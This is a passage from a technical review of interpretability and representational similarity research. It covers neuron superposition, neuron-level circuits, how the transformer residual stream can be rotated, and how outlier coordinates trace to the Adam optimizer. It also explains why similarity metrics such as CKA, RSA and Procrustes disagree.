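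Mixed responses make units harder to match across training runs. Suppose a second network represents the same 200 features but assigns them to different pairs of units. A unit's best match in the second network would usually share one of its four features, giving a correlation of 0.25, and sometimes two, giving a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting the rotated baseline would then leave every unit below the threshold of 0.5, even though the networks share every feature and each network's axes are far from random.

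The share of universal neurons is therefore a poor estimate of how many features two models share. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2025), who instead compared features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found significant agreement between models. An SAE learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

SwiGLU units can also combine features by sign. Their activations can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others, so each sign might have its own meaning. A researcher who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations would miss what the negative activations represent.

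Because of superposition, a label for one unit rarely describes a feature completely. A unit labelled "medical text" may also respond to other features, and other units may respond to medical text. Switching the unit off could then damage several abilities while only weakening the one the researcher wanted to study. Small groups of units can be more informative, since their joint activity can distinguish features that no single unit in the group distinguishes alone.

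### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for a particular behaviour. Because individual neurons often respond to a mix of things, researchers have mostly built circuits from learned features rather than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether learned features were necessary.

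The researchers tested grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons (the circuit) and fixed all the others at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the preference it preserves, after subtracting the preference that remains when every neuron is fixed. If the full model's preference is 5, fixing every neuron reduces it to 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit is complete.

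Circuits built from the MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from its outputs, which are in residual coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which makes the hidden axes privileged. Width might also contribute, since the hidden layer has more coordinates than the output. Repeating the search on randomly rotated hidden activations would test their explanation more directly.

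The method of scoring neurons also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, which average a neuron's effect over several steps between two inputs, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which calculates the effect in one step by treating each nonlinearity as linear around the current input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with SAEs. Both methods multiply a neuron's change in activation by a gradient, so the arbitrary scale of a SwiGLU unit cancels out.

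Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features because they are actual parts of the model. An SAE only approximates the activations, leaving an error that researchers can't easily interpret. It also takes extra training, which researchers would have to repeat to follow a model as it learns. But a circuit of 200 neurons may be harder to understand than one of 200 SAE features, because each neuron may respond to a wider mix of inputs.

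Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons could reveal intermediate steps of reasoning by asking a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same prompt in a different model in 2025, using cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs' computation with sparse learned features. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including groups for Dallas, Texas and saying the name of a capital.

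They then strengthened, weakened or reversed the activity of each group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in line with the group's apparent role. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions.

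These interventions are stronger evidence than the descriptions alone because they show that the neurons affect the answer. The agreement with the transcoder study is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the six groups. None of these experiments tests whether the same neurons would appear in another training run, so the neurons could be useful for explaining this model without being universal.

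Arora and colleagues say that these circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily. They labelled only 23 neurons, which leaves most of the 257 in the Dallas circuit unlabelled. In the grammar test, keeping just over 80% of the preference required about 100,000 connections between neurons. They say that researchers need better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

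## The transformer residual stream

No nonlinearity acts on the residual stream one coordinate at a time, so a transformer can produce exactly the same outputs with its stream rotated. The native axes are still slightly privileged in trained language models, most likely because of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

### How the weights absorb a rotation

Each attention or MLP branch reads the stream through a weight matrix W_in and writes to it through another, W_out. Let the row vector x be the stream for one token and R be an orthogonal matrix. The following changes turn the stream into xR.

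| Weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which starts the stream | E | ER |
| Branch output | W_out | W_outR |
| Branch input | W_in | RᵀW_in |
| Unembedding, which turns the final stream into predictions | U | RᵀU |

Output biases need the same rotation as W_out. All the vectors added to the stream are then rotated, so their sum is too. Each branch's input weights, RᵀW_in, undo the rotation, because xRRᵀW_in = xW_in. The MLP units and attention heads receive the same inputs as before, and their own axes don't change.

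Elhage and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix would cancel in the same way. Normalization narrows this freedom. RMSNorm, which most recent models use, divides the stream by its root-mean-square value. A rotation preserves length, so

RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R.

An uneven stretch would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix could undo that.

Most models also multiply each normalized coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does depend on the axes. For example, dividing a stream of (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). RMSNorm's result differs only by a constant factor. Gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (1.2, 0.8), and if the next layer adds the two coordinates, it gets 2.

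On the rotated axes of the face and house example, the same stream is (−1.4, 4.8), which normalizes to (−0.28, 0.96). Applying the gains to these values would double the component along the wrong direction. Moving the gains into the next layer's weights before rotating avoids this. The weights (1, 1) become (2, 1), which rotate to (0.4, 2.2), and the result is 0.4 × (−0.28) + 2.2 × 0.96 = 2, as before. In general, W_in becomes Rᵀ diag(g) W_in, where g lists the gains, and the normalization step no longer applies any gains.

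LayerNorm, the older form of normalization, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the part of the stream that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction that the native axes define. But the stream is a sum, so subtracting the mean from each vector that enters it has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the total. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, therefore multiply the embedding and every W_out by

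M = I − 11ᵀ/d,

where 1 is a column of d ones. This matrix subtracts the mean in advance. The next layer's weights and biases absorb LayerNorm's gains and offsets, which leaves a plain RMSNorm that allows any rotation. The conversion is exact, apart from rounding.

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embedding and its unembedding. The conversion changes the two differently, so the rotated model has to store them separately.

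With LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of a token's vector also leaves the output unchanged, even if the number differs from token to token. Unlike a rotation, this shift can affect CKA because it changes the inner products between tokens.

### Compression methods that use the rotation

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to make models smaller. They rotated the stream onto its principal components and deleted the directions with the least variance. The principal components differed between blocks, so each block needed its own rotation, and the residual connection needed an extra matrix to convert between rotations.

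At a slicing level of 25%, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT-66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B. The team had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms on the native axes, but perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. Deleting small native coordinates therefore did much more damage than deleting small principal components, although deleting randomly chosen axes might have been just as damaging.

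A second method, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), makes models easier to store at low precision. Some coordinates of the stream have far larger values than the rest. With only 4 bits per number, the available values must be spaced widely to cover these outliers, so smaller values are rounded badly.

If a computer can store only whole multiples of one-seventh of a vector's largest value, the steps for (20, 1, −1, 2) are 2.86 wide. The vector is stored as (20, 0, 0, 2.86), with a total squared error of 2.7. A Hadamard rotation, whose matrix entries all have the same absolute value, turns the original vector into (11, 8, 10, 11). The steps are then 1.57 wide, and the squared error falls to 0.35.

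Rotating Llama-2 70B in this way allows its weights and activations to be stored in 4 bits with a perplexity increase of at most 0.47. Most of the rotations can be merged into the weights, but a few, such as the one inside the MLP, must be computed each time the model runs.

Rotation helps less when a whole token has a massive activation. *DFRot* (2024) found that rotating such tokens did not greatly reduce their rounding error. These massive activations are rare but can distort other measurements, including tests for privileged axes.

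### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimizer

Large values keep appearing in the same few coordinates of the residual stream, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other in large transformers, and Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in 2023. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates were outliers, defined as coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a large batch of text.

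They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A feature that points in a random direction contributes approximately normally distributed values to the coordinates, so a sum of such features is also close to normal, with a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

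A very small number of coordinates can make kurtosis high, though. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A high value therefore shows that at least some axes are special, but not whether the rest are, or whether the special axes recur across models.

Elhage and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the outliers. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, and the outliers remained. They then tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic favoured the native axes. Neither rotating a finished model nor training one with fixed rotations built in changed the loss much.

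One of these models used the same rotation R for every branch, applying R on the way into the stream and Rᵀ on the way out. The two rotations cancel, so apart from rounding, this is the original model with a rotated stream. As expected, the stream had a kurtosis near 3, and the outliers appeared on the axes the branches computed in. A second model gave every read and write its own rotation, so the branches no longer shared any axes. It trained equally well, but the outliers almost vanished, so shared axes were necessary for large outliers.

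The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes rotates the step with them. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size.

For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Adam's first step moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take Adam's first step there and rotate back, the direction becomes (1.41, 0), so only the first weight moves. With SGD, the direction is (4, 1) in both cases.

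In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the residual stream activations rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the lack of outliers wasn't due to a shorter run.

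This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in Caples and Neuhaus's model. They call it conclusive, but they used one small model and measured only kurtosis. Their experiment does not show how Adam produces the outliers, or whether Adam also causes ordinary coordinates to have tuning that recurs in other models.

### Evidence from other optimizers

Other settings and optimizers can reduce the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grew more slowly in a 130-million-parameter model trained on code when the learning rate was lowered, when the small constant that Adam adds when it divides by gradient size was raised, or when SOAP replaced Adam. SOAP computes its updates on axes derived from the gradients and then rotates the updates back, so its adjustments don't follow the native axes.

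*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the difference. Adam tends to isolate large values in single channels, while SOAP spreads them across several. The paper proves that, for small steps, the leading term in kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under an optimizer that scales each weight separately. The proof omits smaller terms, and the paper studies image compression rather than language.

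Muon, a newer optimizer, offers another possible test. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts the singular directions of a whole gradient matrix, whereas Adam adjusts each entry. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates Muon's update with it, so Muon should favor the native axes less than Adam does. Some advantage may remain, because developers usually train embeddings and biases with Adam, and both can add directly to the stream.

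*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon gives weight matrices nearly equal singular values, while Adam gives them uneven ones. This result doesn't answer the question about axes, because a rotation leaves singular values unchanged. Running the rotation test on two otherwise identical models, one trained with Muon and one with Adam, would address it directly.

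Adam's dependence on the axes can also affect performance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that some random rotations of a model's parameter space made Adam perform worse, while others preserved or improved its performance. This is compatible with the equal losses Elhage and colleagues found, because they rotated only the axes of the residual stream, and a rotation of parameter space can mix weights in many other ways.

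### The rotation test in 12 language models

De Varda and colleagues tested whether ordinary residual coordinates recur across 12 models with 124 million to about 3 billion parameters. The models came from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one model each from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running state as it reads each token instead of using attention.

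The activations come from the residual stream after each block, not from the hidden units of the MLP, and are averaged over the tokens in each sentence. The averages exclude the first token, and also the last one if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and including them had inflated the results.

The comparison used 627 sentences and paired the reference model, Pythia-160M, with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. For each pair, the rotation test was run in both directions and the scores were averaged over four depths.

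The mean correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation for all 12 pairs, by 0.021 on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more similar overall without making the native axes noticeably more important.

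All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, so they are not fully independent, and a peculiarity of that model could affect them all. The other comparisons reduce this concern because they don't involve a reference model.

### Brain responses and linguistic features

The comparison with brains used scans of nine people reading the same sentences in two experiments, and matched each voxel in the brain's language network to a single coordinate of a model. Rotation lowered the mean correlation by about 17% in the first experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by about 27% in the second, from 0.071 to 0.052. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

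The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. A voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. Most participants had three sessions, and a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the average of the three. So noise explains only part of the low correlations, and a single coordinate predicts a voxel poorly even on the best available axes.

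The third comparison used labelled features. Three sets contained pairs of correct and incorrect items, testing the endings of invented words (the Wug test), grammar (BLiMP) and category membership, such as whether caterpillars are insects or gems. For the other two sets, people rated 13,372 words on six senses, such as sight and touch, and on three aspects of emotion. The last column below gives the correlation after the best single rotation for all the features together.

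| Feature set | Native minus random | Models where native was higher | Best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

The native axes scored well below the best rotation for every model and target, though they came closer with the brain data. Across all voxels in the language network, the mean correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best.

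If there is only one target, such as correct versus incorrect grammar, the best rotation points one axis along the direction that predicts it best. The ceiling for features is then the score of a linear probe, which can use every coordinate. De Varda and colleagues showed that one rotation could serve all 16 feature tasks at once. This is less surprising given that the tasks have only 23 target dimensions in total and even the smallest models have hundreds of axes. The gap to the ceiling shows that single coordinates are much worse than learned directions, but not that the models could easily have put each feature on its own coordinate.

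De Varda and colleagues also fitted ridge regressions that predicted each feature from all the coordinates. In every model, the weights were more unequal on the native axes than on random ones, so the predictions relied more heavily on a few coordinates. They suggest that such sparse readouts might reduce interference between features, but they didn't test this.

### When the preference appears

To find out when the preference arises, the team compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes and 29 training checkpoints. Before training, the native axes scored 0.003 higher than random ones on average, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the difference was between 0.009 and 0.017, depending on model size. The largest increase came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing at the last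 checkpoint.

Overall similarity changed differently over training. In all but the smallest model size, the native and random matching scores both peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and partly recovered. RSA scores, which rotation does not affect, kept rising in the two largest sizes. So the growing preference for the native axes is not just a side effect of the models becoming more alike.

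Several checks support the main result. The native axes scored higher than random ones in all 32 combinations of four depths and eight targets, and 28 of the differences were significant. Using all the language voxels instead of only the most repeatable ones led to the same conclusions.

Requiring matched pairs to correlate positively, instead of also counting negative correlations, made the result of the second brain experiment marginal. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to the largest GPT-2 model, where all the coordinates in the late layers rise and fall together. A random rotation gives some axes the opposite sign, so they can match voxels that the native axes can't.

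These results, like other average matching scores, don't show how many coordinates contribute. Reporting the scores for each coordinate, with and without the known outliers, would show this and whether de Varda and colleagues measured the same phenomenon as the work on kurtosis.

### Why training can favour axes that the function leaves free

The transformer architecture allows any rotation of the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem doesn't apply to residual coordinates because the theorem requires a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Training could still produce some rotations more often than others.

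Kornblith and colleagues' argument from random starting weights implies that the native axes have no advantage on average across training runs, but only if the normalization treats all axes alike and the optimizer's steps rotate with the gradient. Adam's steps don't rotate with the gradient. Learned gains and LayerNorm's mean subtraction treat the axes differently, although experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggest that neither is the main cause of the outliers.

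De Varda and colleagues propose an explanation for how Adam could lead to shared tuning. Each residual coordinate is a weighted sum of many MLP units, and Adam scales the update to each weight separately. If a coordinate comes to depend mainly on a few units, its tuning will resemble theirs. Some MLP units recur across models, so the coordinate could recur too. If the units are uncorrelated, a unit that supplies 9% of a coordinate's variance correlates with it at 0.3, while one of 1,000 equal contributors correlates at only 0.03. If the explanation is right, the coordinates that match best across models should depend on the MLP units that match best, which researchers could check in existing models.

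Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, gives further evidence that a model's function does not determine its axes. Oskin trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and aligned two from different seeds using the directions their unembeddings read. The two models' middle layers still represented the same concepts along directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. In 25 other runs, Oskin built one of 13 fixed rotations into each model, and the models reached the same quality whichever rotation they had.

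These experiments cover one small architecture, and only five of nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model. They also don't rule out the weak preference that de Varda and colleagues found. In a stream of 768 coordinates, the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by about 2 degrees, so a slight tendency to align would be hard to see in an average angle.

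### Reading a single coordinate

The results are consistent across models, brains and features, which is good evidence that residual coordinates aren't completely arbitrary. But the effects are small, so they give much less support for interpreting coordinates one at a time. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.27 shares about 7% of its variance with its best match in another model, compared with about 6% for a correlation of 0.25. A label based on that match would leave over 90% of the coordinate's variation unexplained.

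Before naming a coordinate after a feature, a researcher should check on new text that it predicts the feature better than the best of an equal number of randomly rotated axes. The researcher should then compare the coordinate with a linear probe. If the probe predicts the feature much better, the feature lies mostly in other coordinates, and changing the named one may have little effect on the feature while disturbing everything else that coordinate carries.

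Outlier coordinates are worth studying individually because they are few and large, and can dominate distances between activations. For most other work on single units, MLP hidden units are a better choice. The nonlinearity fixes their axes, and in tests by Arora and colleagues, circuits made of these units were much smaller than circuits made of residual coordinates.

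## Why similarity metrics disagree in practice

Researchers who apply several metrics to the same networks often reach different conclusions about which networks are similar. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues (posted 2024, revised July 2026), who compared methods for scoring how well networks match the brain. Ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores. RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64, although both methods compare similarity matrices.

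Metrics with correlations of this size can still disagree often. If the scores are normally distributed, two metrics with a correlation of 0.73 rank about 24% of pairs of networks in opposite orders. At 0.64, the figure is 28%.

Two metrics can disagree without either being wrong, because each ignores different changes to the representations. Researchers need an outside standard to judge between them, and have tried several.

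### Damage that a metric should detect

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging similarity metrics like statistical tests. A good metric should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

A first test compared pairs of BERT models, an early type of transformer, trained from different random seeds. The seventh layers of two such models should be fairly similar, but projection-weighted CCA placed them further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single model.

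CKA did worse on a test of sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They then looked for the point at which the change measured by each metric exceeded the difference it measured between two random seeds. Accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%.

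| Metric | Components deleted at that point | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is insensitive to many differences between representations because the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and another 100 directions with a variance of 1 each. Deleting all the low-variance directions removes half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and modified layers is still 0.995, while the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.71.

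Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark. In each set, they took the best-performing representation as a reference and measured every other representation's distance from it under the metric and the gap in performance. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and performance gap for some of the language tests.

| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
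|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA and CCA each did well on some tests and less well on others, while Procrustes was usually close to the best. None predicted well how models trained from scratch with different seeds would handle unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that those models may have varied too little in accuracy, or that two sources of randomness were harder to account for than one.

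### Model families and behaviour

A metric can also be judged by whether it groups networks of the same kind. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares metrics by how well they separate families among 35 networks, all trained on ImageNet. The families differ in architecture and in whether training used labels. The measure of separation, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

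Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judged the metrics against behaviour instead. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 vision models, mostly from the layer just before the output. The 20 datasets included sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, flowers and faces. For each pair of models, they measured how similar the classifiers' answers were, including which images they got wrong. They then correlated this behavioural similarity with each metric's scores across all pairs.

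| Metric | Separation of families (d′), Wu and colleagues | Correlation with behaviour, Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 1.55 (projection-weighted) | 0.22 |

Regression and CCA came last on both standards, but the order of the other three metrics reversed. The difference between the standards is clearer with soft matching, which separated families well in Wu and colleagues' study (d′ = 3.59) and was the best metric for telling convnets from transformers in Bo and colleagues' study. But the behavioural measures barely distinguished these architectures. A metric that detects differences between units can therefore be accurate and still reveal little about behaviour.

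Separating families is a debatable goal. In *Measuring the Measures*, a shorter study of the same 35 models, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the goal rests on human intuition, because networks from different families may really converge. For example, when they combined all the metrics in their longer study, convnets trained without labels grouped with transformers trained without labels rather than with convnets of the same design trained on labels.

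The combined score had a d′ of 11.84, about three times that of any single metric. Some of this gain may come from how the metrics were combined. The method repeatedly averages each model's similarities with those of its nearest neighbours, which tightens clusters whether or not it adds information.

Two studies can also use the same name for different calculations. Bo and colleagues base their Procrustes score on the distance between whole layers, while Wu and colleagues average the correlations of individual units after the best rotation. In the longer study, Wu and colleagues describe RSA as unaffected by rotation, but they correlate stimuli across units, which makes their version depend on the axes. This probably had little effect on their ranking, since linear CKA, which is unaffected by rotation, scored almost the same.

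### Does regression track behaviour among good networks?

Bo and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should prefer metrics that preserve overall geometry. They attribute the weak result for regression to its flexibility, since it can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's, even though the two networks behave very differently. They also averaged the scores for the two directions of prediction, which hides any difference between them.

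Yamins and Nayebi object to Bo and colleagues' choice of models, which included AlexNet, ResNet, ViT and Swin networks with random weights. These networks perform poorly, and Yamins and Nayebi argue that RSA and CKA did well because they are sensitive to the difference between random and trained weights. They predict the opposite result among networks that all solve a hard task, where copying and rescaling units would change RSA and CKA scores without changing behaviour, but would not affect regression scores.

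In the original study, how well a similarity metric correlates with behaviour seems to depend heavily on the mix of trained and untrained models. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with only 0.55 for regression and 1.68 for the weakest behavioural measure. Suppose 15 of the 19 models were trained and four were untrained, which gives 105 pairs of trained networks and 60 mixed pairs. Even if neither metric tracked behaviour within either group of pairs, the difference between the groups would produce correlations with behaviour of about 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.16 for regression.

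The reported correlations were 0.70 and 0.30. This calculation is rough, since it leaves out pairs of untrained networks and assumes similar spreads in both groups. But it shows that the mixture alone could produce nearly the whole gap between the two metrics. It doesn't establish that regression would do better without the untrained networks.

Regression scores may not track how similarly networks behave. If the scores are near the maximum for every pair of good networks, they vary too little to track anything. Regression also loses its advantage if networks contain different idle features, because those features lower its score without affecting behaviour.

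A direct test would use only trained networks with similar, high accuracy, and compare each metric with the networks' errors on individual images. If Yamins and Nayebi are right, then adding untrained networks should reverse the ranking of the metrics. Bo and colleagues' data would allow a small version of this test, but a convincing one needs more networks, with several training runs of each design. In August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi left the test to future work. Wu and colleagues had already used only trained networks but didn't measure behaviour.

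The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues. Their 100 BERT models, fine-tuned with different seeds, had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on pairs with misleading word overlap. Projection-weighted CCA, which permits more linear changes than the other two metrics, tracked those differences best, and CKA tracked them worst. This fits the prediction, but the test didn't include regression, and CKA did better than CCA on the numerical test.

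### Recording only some of the units

Metrics can also disagree in comparisons with brains because researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons in an area. Neurons with similar tuning often lie close together, so an electrode array in one place can heavily oversample one kind.

Unequal sampling of neurons changes the weights in the similarity matrix, just as scaling or copying units does. Suppose half the neurons in an area share a response u to faces and the other half share a response v to houses. If u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the area's similarity matrix is proportional to uuᵀ + vvᵀ. If the electrodes pick up nine face neurons for every house neuron, the sample's matrix is proportional to 9uuᵀ + vvᵀ. The CKA between the sample and the whole area is then 0.78, the same score as when one unit's responses were tripled in the earlier example.

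An extreme case gives a simple formula. Suppose an area consists of K patches, and no unit in one patch correlates with any unit in another. If Gₖ is the centred similarity matrix of patch k, these matrices are orthogonal to one another, and suppose they all have the same norm g. The whole area's matrix is their sum, with norm g√K. A sample that captures only the first patch therefore has a CKA with the whole area of

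g² / (g × g√K) = 1/√K.

The score is 0.5 with four patches and 0.1 with 100. But regression from a model that contains every patch can predict the recorded units perfectly, whichever patch they come from. Regression in the other direction, from the recorded units to the whole area, explains only 1/K of the area's variance.

Recording more neurons reduces random error, but if the sampling is still biased in this way, the similarity score converges to the wrong value. The next table gives approximate CKA scores with the whole area for ten patches, assuming that all units within a patch respond identically.

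| Units recorded | Random sample from all ten patches | Sample from one patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Recording more neurons or correcting for sample size helps only with the noise. To reduce the bias, researchers need to record from more places or weight each neuron to reflect how common its type is in the area.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that biased sampling could explain some of the disagreement between metrics that Soni and colleagues found. The disagreement could also come from real differences between networks in features that don't matter for the task. They propose testing whether the metrics agree better after more even sampling and after canonicalization, a correction that gives all functionally equivalent versions of a layer the same similarity matrix. If more even sampling alone removes most of the disagreement, biased sampling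 was the main cause.

### Scores that arise by chance

Metrics also disagree because unrelated layers get a higher score on some of them than on others. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by using the scores from shuffled stimuli to put a metric on a new scale:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ).

Here τ is a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. Any negative result becomes zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.34, a CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.24, and a perfect score stays at 1.

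Searching through layers creates a second problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, so the highest score will be well above average even if the models have nothing in common. Calibrating each comparison before taking the maximum doesn't solve this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers, search for the best pair again, and repeat. The resulting maximum scores show how high the best score would be by chance.

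They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that the representations of more capable models are converging, even between vision and language. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were stimuli. At that ratio, CKA would be about 0.89 even for unrelated layers with independent units of equal variance.

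They also tested a local metric that finds each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two lists share. Its score for unrelated layers is about 10/1,023, or 0.01, regardless of the number of units. The table gives the correlation between each metric's scores and the language model's capability.

| Metric | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
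| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. The remaining correlations for CKA and Procrustes aren't zero, so the results weaken the case for global convergence without ruling it out.

Calibration by shuffling assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable, so related stimuli, such as frames from the same video, need to stay together. Shuffling also removes every relationship between two layers, including those that come from simple image properties such as colour. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that the layers are related, but not that they compute the same thing. Calibration also does not correct for biased recording.

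### Similar distances between inputs, different tuning

Even a well-calibrated comparison of geometry can miss a large difference between units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a difference in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small convnets to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra training goal that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. The networks reached about 98.5% accuracy with or without this goal.

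Bertram and colleagues distinguish two ways of viewing the same activations. In the decoding view, which is the usual one, each stimulus is a point. In the encoding view, each unit is a point, and units with similar tuning lie close together. They compare two clouds of units using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which uses the correspondence between units that best preserves the distances within each cloud.

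The next table compares both kinds of network with ordinary ones, using 20 training runs of each. The last row gives their accuracy on strongly blurred images.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Additional clustering goal |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the clouds of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

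The first three scores didn't change significantly, even though the units went from broad tuning to strong preferences for single digits. As in the face and house example, tuning can change while distances stay the same. The drop in accuracy on blurred images is small but statistically significant, so networks with nearly identical geometry on ordinary digits can behave differently on unusual ones.

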